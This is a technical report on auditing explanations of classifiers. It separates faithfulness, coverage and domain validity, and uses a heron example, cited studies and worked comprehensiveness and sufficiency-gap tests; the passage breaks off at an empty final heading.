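# Explanations that are faithful yet describe the wrong part of the evidence

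## Three questions to ask of an explanation

An image classifier is a program that labels photographs. It learns from labelled examples and stores what it learns in millions of numbers, which nobody can read as a set of rules. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations. In the broad sense an auditor needs, an explanation is any statement of what a model's output was based on.

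Suppose a classifier returns "little blue heron" for a photograph of a bird, and the explanation consists of two words, "wetland habitat". (The phrase is a real one. It comes from *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), by Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, where the classifier had mislabelled a jay. Take the simpler situation in which the bird is a heron and the label is right.)

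Anyone checking the classifier has three questions to ask about those two words, and a good answer to one does not settle the other two. The first is whether the wetland pushed the classifier towards "heron" at all. This is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation's content is true of the model's behaviour. If the wetland did have an effect, the second question is how much of the decision it accounted for, compared with the bird's plumage, bill and outline. This is a question of coverage, the share of what drives the output that the explanation reports. The third is whether a wetland is a diagnostic feature of herons, which means one that experts in the domain accept as grounds for the label, such as the plumage pattern that defines a species.

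### The forms an explanation takes

An attribution is a list of numbers that gives each input feature a share of importance. For a photograph, the features are pixels or patches, and software usually draws the numbers as a heat map that is brighter where the importance is higher. A rationale is an unweighted subset of the input that serves as the explanation, such as seven words of a film review with the rest greyed out. People often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping only the features with the highest numbers.

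"Wetland habitat" is a phrase, or concept, explanation. The method picks it from a concept bank, a finite list of words or phrases, so the explanation cannot include evidence missing from the list. But words can show which property of an object a classifier used when a heat map shows only the object's location. *TextCAM* (2025) describes a test on simple scenes with two classifiers built on the same network, one for an object's shape and one for its colour. Given a red ball, both heat maps highlighted the ball, and only the words, "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier, distinguished the two.

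Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can give readable reasons for their own answers. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that the same process generates both the answer and the reasons, without access to any record of how the answer came about. Researchers also explain a model's behaviour by identifying a circuit, the set of internal components they hold responsible for it. Although this involves examining the model directly instead of asking it for reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a tiny hand-labelled circuit may be easy to read but incomplete, while a huge automatically extracted one may be faithful but unreadable.

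### True of the model, or merely convincing

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and their paper is still the usual reference for the distinction. They give the worrying example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge gives legal weight to reasons the model never used.

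Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. For a photograph of an American bullfrog, one method that Yamauchi and colleagues tested produced the explanation "distinctive ribbit sound". Bullfrogs do make a distinctive sound, but a photograph contains no sound, and shifting the classifier's internal representation towards the phrase slightly lowered the score for "bullfrog".

Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately described the model. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. So "wetland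 habitat" sounding like a line from a field guide is not evidence about the classifier.

They also asked researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so it always loses some information, and with enough searching one can always find an input on which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

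Before anyone can measure that degree, though, the explanation has to make a definite claim, and its form alone does not fix one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the case of a rationale. It may mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, or that those words are enough to support it. Each reading has its own test:

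- Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when the tester removes the reported evidence; a large fall is good.
- The sufficiency gap is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only the reported evidence; a small gap is good.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One reason for a split verdict is backup evidence, meaning evidence that would sustain the same output if the reported evidence were gone. (Some versions of these tests, such as the one in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), only record whether the predicted label changes.)

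An explanation can mislead even when the model's design guarantees that it is true. In some text classifiers, one component selects words and a second makes the prediction from those words alone, so the selected words are provably all that the second component received. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reports a test in which another program was given only the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves. For one classifier of news topics, that program recovered the decision about 41% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The classifier may not have used the positions as a code, but nothing in the design rules this out, so a reader who assumed that the selected words mattered for their meaning could be wrong.

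### How much of the decision

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, takes two mottos from the oath that witnesses swear in court. It uses "nothing but the truth" for correctness, which corresponds to faithfulness, and "the whole truth" for completeness, which corresponds to coverage. The influences that an explanation names are its reported evidence, and those it leaves out are its omitted evidence.

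In *Unifying VXAI*, a larger review, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) merge correctness and completeness. They accept that a heat map might correctly highlight one of several relevant features and miss the rest, but argue that a map missing key features misrepresents the model and that nobody can evaluate either property in isolation.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given ten paragraphs and asked how many copies of a work by Roald Dahl had sold. The model answered that the text did not provide the figure. Removing any one of the ten paragraphs changed this answer, but the model's own report assigned all the importance to a single paragraph. The report is true if it means only that this paragraph mattered, though it leaves out the other nine, but it is false if it is meant to divide all the importance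 among the paragraphs.

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. An auditor should discard a false statement, but can keep a true and partial one and look for the rest. Short explanations will always be partial. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a verbal explanation is a compressed account that can't reasonably be expected to include every influence, and that some of what researchers have counted as unfaithfulness in language models may be incompleteness. This is a fair defence of the explanation, but it is less reassuring to someone who relied on it, since the omitted influence may have been the largest one.

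In this report, "coverage" means the share of a decision that the explanation describes, but the word has other uses. Dembinsky and colleagues use it for whether every input gets an explanation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* uses it for whether an explanation stays useful beyond the few examples on which someone found it.

### A proper ground for the label

The wetland is a context cue, something around the object that often appears with the label in the data. The long-legged outline of a wading bird is a shape cue, a general body form that many classes often share. Classifiers can learn from either kind of cue and can come to rely on it too much. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for it. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) repeats the textbook case, in which a model learns to recognize cows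 from pictures of cows in pastures and then fails on cows on beaches.

Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset around the same problem. It consists of cut-out birds on backgrounds of land or water, each labeled only "waterbird" or "landbird". According to *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), the background matches the label in 95% of training images, so a classifier could score 95% on them using only the background.

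An improper ground is harder to define. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Some count a cue as a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Others count any feature whose link with the label is not causal and so may break when conditions change. These definitions can disagree about the wetland cue. Herons do live in wetlands, so the cue will work in most photographs, and birdwatchers use habitat as a hint themselves, but the water does not make the bird a heron.

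Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation, however precise, describes only the model. A circuit gives the reader more information than a heat map does, but that information is still about the network. Readers need other evidence, such as established theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself, to judge whether the network's reasons match anything in the world. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, make the more practical point that deciding that a signal is spurious takes domain expertise. In their example, a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand may predict the patient's age very well in a particular dataset, but any radiologist knows that the tag has no clinical bearing on age.

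### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Put the three questions together and the heron explanation could belong to quite different situations.

| Case | What drives the label "heron" | Explanation | Faithful? | Coverage | Names a diagnostic feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanation | Plumage and bill; the water has no effect | "wetland habitat" | No | None | No |
| Faithful explanation of a model that uses a shortcut | Mostly the water | "wetland habitat" | Yes | High | No |
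| Faithful explanation that reports a minor cue | Mostly plumage, with a little help from the water | "wetland habitat" | Yes | Low | No |
| Faithful explanation that omits the shortcut | Mostly the water, with a little help from the plumage | "blue-grey plumage" | Yes | Low | Yes |

An unfaithful explanation can lead people to reject a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues added marks, such as the hospital tag, to X-ray images and compared models that relied on the marks with models that did not. In the second group, adding a mark changed the prediction to the class associated with that mark for fewer than one image in ten. Attribution methods still sometimes indicated that these models relied on a mark.

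If the classifier does base its decision on the water, the explanation is faithful, and the fault lies with the classifier, not with the explanation method. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about language models, which can give a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how they reached it.

The minor cue is more awkward because everything in the explanation is true, including that the water raised the score for "heron". A reader will naturally but wrongly conclude that the classifier identifies herons by their surroundings, when it would have given the same answer with a car park in the background. A shape cue can mislead in the same way. "Long-legged wading bird" may be true of the decision but leave out the plumage that separated this species from the other herons.

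An auditor is most likely to miss the reverse case. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) reports "dark blue-gray plumage" among its explanations for little blue herons, a feature a birdwatcher would also look for. The plumage may well be the main evidence the classifier used in those pictures. But a classifier that relied mainly on the water, and only slightly on the plumage, could have received the same explanation, which is so plausible that nobody would have a reason to look further.

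"The wrong part of the evidence" can therefore mean evidence that is minor for the model or evidence that is improper for the domain. The water is improper evidence, and it is decisive when the model uses it as a shortcut but minor when the model relies mostly on the plumage. The plumage is proper evidence, but it is minor when the model uses the shortcut.

"Wetland habitat" reads the same in the first three rows of the table, so looking harder at the explanation will not tell those cases apart. Somebody has to change the water and the plumage separately and see how the score changes, and somebody who knows birds has to decide whether the water should have counted. Dembinsky and colleagues draw a grid of sound and faulty models against sound and faulty explanations, and mark only one of its four cells as safe for a person who judges by appearances. Even that grid understates the risk, because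 it has no separate cell for an explanation that is true but leaves out the main evidence.

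## How a true explanation comes to leave out the main evidence

An explanation method reduces a photograph, and everything a classifier computed about it, to two words or a few bright patches. It has to discard nearly all of this material, and it can discard the main evidence too, in any of six ways. An auditor who knows how a particular method discards material also knows what trace to look for.

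### Evidence without a name

A phrase method compares what the classifier responded to with every entry in its concept bank and returns the closest ones. Suppose a classifier recognises little blue herons mainly by the dark tip of the bill, and the bank contains "wetland habitat" and "long-legged wading bird" but nothing about bills. The method will return a phrase about the water or the legs, and if that feature had some effect on the score, the explanation will be true even though it omits the bill.

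*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* lists gaps in the bank as a limitation of its method. A larger bank helps only up to a point, because more descriptions per class also add noise. The paper suggests treating low similarity scores across the whole bank and an unstable ranking as warning signs. The top-ranked phrase alone shows neither, so an auditor also needs the scores.

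An odd word in an explanation can also be a sign, though a weaker one. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, explained several image classifiers with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. For satellite photographs that one classifier had correctly labelled as annual crops, the most widely applicable explanations included "fairy" and "coal". Perhaps the classifier responded to some colour or texture for which "coal" was the nearest available word. But the explanation may also be accurate, and the classifier itself may be odd.

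A name can fit the evidence only partly. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes an automated check that compares the name of each internal feature of a text model with the text fragments that activate the feature most. Many names that failed were too broad or too narrow, or covered a mixture of evidence. Passing the check shows only that a name suits those fragments, not that the feature is enough to produce a given prediction.

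Some classifiers have the finite list built in, scoring an image on named concepts first and then predicting the label from those scores. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) explains that accuracy falls when the concepts miss information the task needs, and that designers can restore it by adding a second pathway for that information. People can't interpret this pathway, and it often doesn't change when a user corrects a named concept by hand. But an auditor at least knows that the omitted evidence is in the second pathway, and can switch it off to see how far accuracy falls.

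### The items below the cut

An attribution for a 300-word review contains 300 numbers, but a reader might see only ten of them. Suppose each of the ten displayed words has 4% of the total importance and each of the other 290 has about 0.2%. All ten displayed numbers are correct, but together they account for only 40% of the importance. The other 60% is spread across the words the reader doesn't see.

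Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, trained a network to predict from the text of beer reviews how highly the reviewer had rated the aroma. For each review, they found a minimal set of words that kept the prediction above a threshold with all the other words masked. They then took the same number of top-ranked words from standard attribution methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. With only these words, the prediction often fell far short of the threshold. Lists long enough to reach it were much longer than the minimal sets.

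The top few words in an attribution can be a poor guide to which words would sustain the output. But the test doesn't establish that a long tail was the cause, since a list that starts with the wrong words would also have to be longer.

If a method reports shares of the total, an auditor can detect a heavy tail of small, undisplayed contributions by adding up the displayed shares and seeing how much is missing. Software often removes this information by rescaling a heat map so that its highest value is always the brightest colour, whether that value is half of the total or a fiftieth.

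### Ranking by presence or by slope

The order of the list depends on what the method measures, and two convenient measurements can both put a minor influence first.

An explanation can leave out the main evidence if it selects concepts by how strongly they are present in the image, since a strong concept may have little influence on the label. In a photograph of a heron in a marsh, water is strongly present whether or not the classifier uses it, so a method that ranks phrases by how well they match the picture will rank water highly. Canizales and colleagues compute the strength of each concept in the classifier's internal representation of an image, but they test influence separately by erasing concepts from the representation and checking whether the label changes.

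The other is slope, meaning how much the score changes when the feature changes slightly. For example, an invented classifier might compute its heron score as min(*p*, 1) + 0.2*w*, where *p* is the amount of plumage evidence and *w* the amount of water. Plumage evidence beyond *p* = 1 adds nothing. In a clear photograph with *p* = 3 and *w* = 1, the score is 1.2, the slope for plumage is 0, and the slope for water is 0.2. A ranking by slope therefore puts water first and gives plumage no weight, even though removing the plumage would lower the score to 0.2 and removing the water would lower it only to 1.0.

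The slopes accurately describe how the score responds to small changes. Canizales and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that measure a classifier's sensitivity to a concept, which don't show whether the concept was necessary or sufficient for the output. An auditor can expose this kind of error by removing features entirely, including some from the bottom of the ranking. If the score drops sharply when a feature with almost no reported importance is removed, that is a sign of this error.

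### Where, but not what

In the TextCAM test with the red ball, the heat map was the same whether the classifier used colour or shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) found the same ambiguity in ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that people generally regard as easy to interpret. ProtoPNet compares patches of a new photograph with prototypes, which are stored patches from training photographs, and adds up the similarities. Its explanation is a pair of patches that supposedly look alike.

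Nauta and colleagues altered one property of each photograph at a time and measured how far its similarity to a prototype fell. They changed hue, saturation and contrast directly, warped the image to disturb shape, and smoothed it to reduce texture. One prototype showed webbed feet. It matched mostly on hue and hardly at all on shape, though a person would assume shape mattered, and its best matches from other species were birds with red feet. For a second prototype, which looked like a red eye, the classifier was matching the dark and light stripes around the eye. A third, a green patch from the spotted catbird, matched on its dotted texture and not on its colour.

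The comparison is fair only if the alterations are about equally severe, so Nauta and colleagues tuned each one to move the network's internal representation by the same average distance. They couldn't separate the properties completely, because smoothing away texture may also soften an outline. Still, an auditor has little choice but to use altered copies like these, because the heat map doesn't show which property mattered.

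Even the location an explanation gives for the evidence can be wrong. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between all of them. After a few rounds of this, the network's record for the patch on a bird's head also contains information from the rest of the picture. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested five classifiers that explain a decision by crediting evidence to parts of the image. They blanked out the pixels of each credited part and measured how much of the part's evidence remained. Between 62% and 108% did, depending on the classifier and the kind of blanking. The contribution credited to a part barely predicted the effect of removing it, with a rank correlation of at most 0.34, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

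Tomczyk and colleagues also made each classifier process every part in isolation from the others. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. Some of that fall occurred because the classifiers had not been trained on images presented this way. PDiscoFormer dropped from 88.8% to 55.9% but recovered to 85.1% after retraining under the new conditions, so the parts must have contained most of the information it needed. ProtoPNet recovered only from 42.6% to 54.3%, well below its original 82.9%. The blanking test is easy to run and gives more direct evidence, because a part that keeps its credit after its pixels are removed was being credited for evidence from elsewhere.

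### One subset out of several

The minimal word sets in the beer reviews came from a search that Carter and colleagues designed to find more than one answer. They call each answer a sufficient input subset. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold, the score above which the decision counts as made.
2. Mask the features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the score least, until none is left.
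3. Restore features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold again. The restored features are the first sufficient subset.
4. Mask that subset in the original input and repeat the search on the remaining features. Stop when they can't reach the threshold.

In one review, the full search found three separate groups of words, each enough on its own for a prediction of good aroma. A method that stopped at the first group would have given a true explanation but left out the other two, which served as backup evidence. A tester can detect this kind of omission by deleting the reported words and seeing that the decision stays the same. Masking every group found by the full search always changes the decision, because it takes the score below the threshold.

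*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) later applied the idea to the image classifiers of its day. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and kept only the 5% of pixels in each image that survived longest in the search, or about 50 out of 1,024. One type of network scored about 92.5% both on complete images and on the remaining pixels alone. New networks trained only on those pixels also reached 92.5%, compared with about 50% for networks trained on randomly chosen pixels. Four people who tried to classify the images from the remaining pixels averaged 19%.

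For ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that masks pixels in batches. A network trained on images missing 90% of their pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, about six points lower than with complete images. The pixels that were enough to identify "pizza" lay mostly on the plate's edge and the table, and those for "giant panda" included bamboo. They called this fault overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing a person would recognise as meaningful.

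The new networks, however, might have learned partly from the pattern of the mask. A classifier guided the choice of pixels, so their positions may encode its prediction, much as the positions of selected words did in Jacovi and Goldberg's test.

Two smaller findings matter more to an auditor. One network scored 94.8% on a set of remnants, but a second network of the same design, trained on the same data from a different random start, scored only 25.8% on them. And on CIFAR-10, the faster search found different subsets, concentrated near the edges of the images. For one network, the subsets from the first search had been concentrated along the bottom border because of how that search broke ties. All of these subsets were sufficient, but which one appeared in the explanation depended partly on the search.

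Estimates of how many explanations an image has vary a lot. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divided images into 49 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that were enough for a confident classification. It found about two sets per image if they could not overlap, and about five if they could share one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also allowed one shared patch, but reported more than one explanation for only about 30% of images. Those images would need around 14 explanations each to bring the average to five, so differences in how the two papers searched probably explain part of the gap. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, also find that many images have several explanations, and argue that a tool that returns only one severely limits what people can learn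 about the classifier.

An image can have far more explanations when they are built from concepts instead of patches. Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of minimal concept set. An abductive explanation preserves the label when every other concept is erased, and a contrastive explanation changes the label when it is erased. For satellite photographs of lakes that one classifier had labelled as pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image, while another, limited to sets of at most two concepts, found about four. Other averages in the study ranged from a handful to well over a thousand, so thousands per image is the upper end of the results.

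Ten thousand explanations are too many for a person to read, but most of them apply to only a few images. Canizales and colleagues grouped images by the classifier's behaviour, such as all the cars it labelled correctly. For most behaviours, ten or fewer explanations were enough that at least one applied to every image. They call this coverage, and it measures the share of images that have an applicable explanation. If "harbour" is sufficient for the label "ship" in every photograph of a group, it covers the whole group, even though it may omit the hull, the water and everything else that would also have been sufficient.

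### Joint evidence credited to one feature

Sometimes no single feature is enough, and the output depends on a combination. Carter and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two idealised classifiers. Let *g*₁ to *g*ₙ each measure the evidence in a separate group of features, and suppose that each exceeds the threshold on its own group.

- If the score is max(*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ), any one group is enough, and the search returns *n* separate subsets.
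- If the score is min(*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ), the classifier needs all the groups, and the search returns one subset that contains them all.

A list of single features can't express either structure. Suppose that a classifier says "little blue heron" only when it finds both a particular bill and blue-grey plumage. A method that must name one feature will name one of these, and the reader will conclude that it was enough. Methods that erase concepts singly have the opposite problem as well, because they miss combinations in which no member matters until the others have gone. In some of the ship photographs that Canizales and colleagues examined, the label changed only after they erased two concepts together, "bay" and "countryside". (The second had a negative strength, so the classifier's representation pointed away from countryside.)

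Joint evidence can be detected because the effects of removing features separately don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, which is one reason to build the combinations into the model instead. Tomczyk and colleagues designed a bird classifier that processes six parts of the image separately, then adds a term for each of the 15 possible pairs. The score is the exact sum of these terms, and evidence that exists only in a pair is credited to that pair. The pair terms improved accuracy by 0.8 points overall, but by 2.9 points on the quarter of images in which the individual parts were most ambiguous. Joint evidence therefore seems to matter most in the difficult cases, which are also the ones people are most likely to audit. The design still doesn't show whether a wing's colour or its shape mattered.

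### Whether a minimal explanation is the reason

Many methods deliberately return the smallest evidence that preserves the output. For medical images, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026) propose *Med-CAM*, which trains a small network on each image to produce a mask that is as small as possible while keeping the classifier's label and internal activity close to the original. They argue that the smallest sufficient region reveals "the true basis of the model's reasoning", and that a doctor can check whether it lies on a lesion or on something irrelevant. Canizales and colleagues add the practical argument that explanations of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones did.

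A sufficient subset is useful because testing has shown that it is enough to produce the classifier's label, and one such subset can expose a fault. If a plate's edge and a table are enough to produce the label "pizza", the classifier has a problem, even if it can also use other evidence.

Part of an image can be enough to produce a classifier's label and still leave out much of the evidence behind its confidence. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found that three classifiers needed on average about 4% of an image's pixels to keep the same label, but about 53% to restore their original confidence. In one photograph of a washbasin, the minimal subset of pixels kept the label, but confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04. That subset explains why the classifier ranked "washbasin" first, but almost nothing about why it was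 fairly sure.

A subset of the evidence that is sufficient on its own can stop being sufficient when more evidence is added. Kelly and Chockler found a small group of pixels that produced "ladybug" on a blank background. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to a young newt, and the complete photograph produced "ladybug" again. The concept study's quick test of sufficiency assumes that this kind of reversal doesn't happen, so that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original label. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that the assumption holds for their models. They work with concepts rather than pixels, so the ladybug result doesn't refute theirs, but an auditor should check the assumption for each new model.

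An explanation can also leave out evidence against the label, because a method that looks for the least evidence sufficient for a diagnosis isn't designed to report signs against it. Suhail and colleagues report that when their mask hid everything outside the selected evidence, average confidence rose from 85% to 96% on slides of breast tissue and from 75% to 93% on skin lesions. They present this as an improvement. But if the masked image is a fair test, something in the hidden area had been lowering the classifier's confidence, and a doctor would want to know what it was.

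A minimal explanation is best described as a sufficient reason for the output, given a certain threshold and way of masking. To call it the reason, an auditor would also have to show that masking it changes the output. Kelly and Chockler call an explanation "complete" only if it passes both tests. When they masked the complete explanation for a colobus monkey, which included the muzzle, the classifier called the animal a guenon, another kind of monkey. Much of the remaining picture was still good evidence for "monkey", but the masked pixels had distinguished one kind from another.

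## Testing how much of a decision an explanation covers

If an auditor masks the reported evidence and the label changes, the reported evidence mattered. But the result leaves open how much everything else mattered. Measuring coverage takes several steps, in this order:

1. State what the explanation claims.
2. List the candidate evidence without consulting the explanation.
3. Remove the reported evidence.
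4. Keep only the reported evidence.
5. Hold the reported evidence fixed and vary the rest.
6. Remove the reported evidence together with suspected backup evidence.
7. Repeat the tests with random selections of equal size.

### Before editing the input

The explanation "wetland habitat" could mean that the model would not have produced the label "heron" without the water, that the water alone would have been enough to produce it, or that the water contributed more than anything else. Shanklin and colleagues note that people can also read an attribution's numbers as predictions of how far the score would move if each feature changed, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the top few features. The auditor should write down the reading that users will rely on before seeing any results, because someone who chooses afterwards can often find a test that the explanation passes.

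A tester can only remove evidence that somebody has thought of, so the list of candidates matters. If the list comes from the explanation, every test will miss the evidence that the explanation omits. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a classifier that works through named concepts, and an auditor could borrow their method for listing those concepts. For each class, they asked a language model for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For a heron, these questions should produce diagnostic features, context cues and some properties that herons share with other birds. They won't produce a photographer's watermark or a hospital's tag, so somebody who knows how the images were collected should add to the list.

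Some datasets come with "correct" explanations that people marked by hand. These can supply candidates to test, but they can't establish which explanation is right for a model. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues warn in *F-Fidelity* (2024) that they reflect people's understanding of an image, which may not match the model's.

### Removing and keeping the reported evidence

Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the label it gave to the input *x*, and let *R* be the reported evidence. The tester follows the score of that same label throughout, even if another label overtakes it on an edited input. The two basic measures are then:

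- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)
- sufficiency gap = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 for text classifiers. Researchers still use them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) chose them because they take little compute and because a 2022 comparison with four other measures found that they favoured more faithful explanations.

An invented bird classifier shows how they work. It uses three cues, each present (1) or absent (0): plumage *P*, body shape *B* and wetland *W*. All three are present in the photograph being tested. Suppose the score for "heron" is 3*P* + *B* + *W*, which comes to 5, and the explanation is "long-legged bird in a wetland", or {*W*, *B*}.

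Removing the wetland and the body shape lowers the score from 5 to 3, so comprehensiveness is 2. Keeping only those two features lowers it from 5 to 2, so the sufficiency gap is 3. The explanation is true, but both measures show that it covers two fifths of the score. The plumage it omits accounts for the other three fifths.

### Varying the rest

Keeping only the reported evidence and removing everything else tests that evidence against a single background. In the invented classifier, plumage and body shape could take four combinations of values. If the explanation had named only the wetland, holding *W* at 1 and trying all four would give scores from 1 to 5, so the wetland alone determines very little of the score.

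A tester could replace the bird in a real photograph with other birds, keeping the same water. If the score for "little blue heron" stays high when the bird is a duck, the decision depends mainly on the water. If the score drops sharply, the classifier was also using something about the bird.

In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example, the classifier labelled the image a newt once a few more pixels were restored, which is a good reason not to rely on one background. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) presents a method for finding a set of features that preserves the label "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features". But the experiments fill every excluded feature with a fixed value, so they show only that the set is enough with that filling. Supporting the broader claim would require tests with many other fillings.

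The tester should record rises in the score as well as falls, because omitted evidence can count against the label, as it seemed to in Suhail and colleagues' medical images.

### Finding backup and joint evidence

Suppose instead that the score is 4·max(*P*, *W*), so either the plumage or the wetland is enough for the full score of 4. The explanation is "wetland". Keeping only the wetland leaves the score at 4, a perfect sufficiency gap of 0. Removing it also leaves the score at 4, because the plumage is enough on its own, so comprehensiveness is 0 as well. An auditor who had run only the removal test might conclude that the classifier doesn't use the wetland. Removing only the plumage wouldn't change the score either. Only removing both lowers the score to 0, which shows that each can substitute for the other.

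In a third version the score is 4·*P*·*W*, so the classifier needs both cues. Removing the wetland reduces the score from 4 to 0, which gives "wetland" the maximum comprehensiveness of 4. But keeping only the wetland also reduces the score to 0, so the sufficiency gap is 4, the worst possible result. Someone who saw only the comprehensiveness would think that the explanation covered the whole decision.

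| Score for "heron" | Full score | Explanation | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*P* + *B* + *W* | 5 | *W*, *B* | 2 | 3 |
| 4·max(*P*, *W*) | 4 | *W* | 0 | 0 |
| 4·max(*P*, *W*) | 4 | *P*, *W* | 4 | 0 |
| 4·*P*·*W* | 4 | *W* | 4 | 4 |
| 4·*P*·*W* | 4 | *P*, *W* | 4 | 0 |

Adding comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap helps check whether the effects of the reported and omitted evidence simply add up. If they do, the sum equals the full score, as with 2 and 3 in the first row, because all three classifiers score 0 when every cue is absent. A smaller sum, such as 0 out of 4, suggests that the omitted evidence can act as a backup for the reported evidence. A larger sum, such as 8 out of 4, suggests that the two have a joint effect. If the score isn't 0 with every cue removed, the sum should be compared with the full score minus that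 remaining score. A matching sum doesn't prove that the effects add up, because backup and joint effects in the same input can cancel out.

So coverage can't always be expressed as a single percentage. In the second row, the coverage of "wetland" is 0% when measured by removal and 100% when measured by retention. Reporting both results, with the joint removal that explains them, is better than averaging them into 50%.

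Ten candidate pieces of evidence can be removed in 1,023 combinations. An auditor can start by removing the reported evidence together with each candidate that would be enough on its own to produce the decision, because those candidates are the most likely backups.

### Random selections of equal size

A large fall in the score may only mean that the model performs badly when any evidence is removed. The tester therefore needs to compare it with the fall from removing the same amount of evidence at random.

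Shi and colleagues ran this comparison on their concept-based classifier. It scores an image on thousands of named concepts, works out how much each contributes to each label, and adds up the five largest contributions. It correctly labelled 81.74% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The researchers then removed the concepts that contributed most, or kept only those. They did the same with equal numbers of concepts chosen at random from those with positive contributions.

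| Number of concepts | Accuracy removing the top ones | Removing random ones | Keeping the top ones | Keeping random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.91% | 74.51% | 47.44% | 18.34% |
| 2 | 31.62% | 62.48% | 70.73% | 36.15% |
| 3 | 12.87% | 47.80% | 79.16% | 54.91% |
| 5 | 3.86% | 22.08% | 81.72% | 76.42% |

Removing the top three concepts lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points. Removing three random concepts lowered it by 34 points, so only about half of the loss came from choosing the top three in particular. Without this control, an auditor might attribute the whole loss to the explanation's choice of concepts.

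Three randomly chosen concepts are a demanding control because, according to Shi and colleagues, each prediction draws on only about ten candidates. If there were exactly ten, a random three would include at least one of the top three about 71% of the time. The top concepts still did clearly better than the random ones, which is good evidence that the ranking reflects what the classifier uses.

The last row is less impressive than it looks because the classifier adds up only five contributions, so keeping the top five was almost bound to restore its accuracy. On a dataset of 200 bird species, keeping five restored it exactly, to 76.46%. Using three concepts is a fairer test on that dataset. Keeping only the top three gave 72.59% accuracy, compared with 57.24% for three random ones. Removing the top three left 7.58%, compared with 27.24% when three random ones were removed.

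These figures describe accuracy over thousands of images, so an auditor can't use them to determine the coverage of any single explanation. Shi and colleagues edited the concept values inside the classifier rather than the pixels. They showed that the final label depends on, for example, the value called "wetland", but that value might depend on reeds or the bird's legs. They acknowledge that checking what each concept value responds to remains an open problem.

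### When the explanation contains numbers

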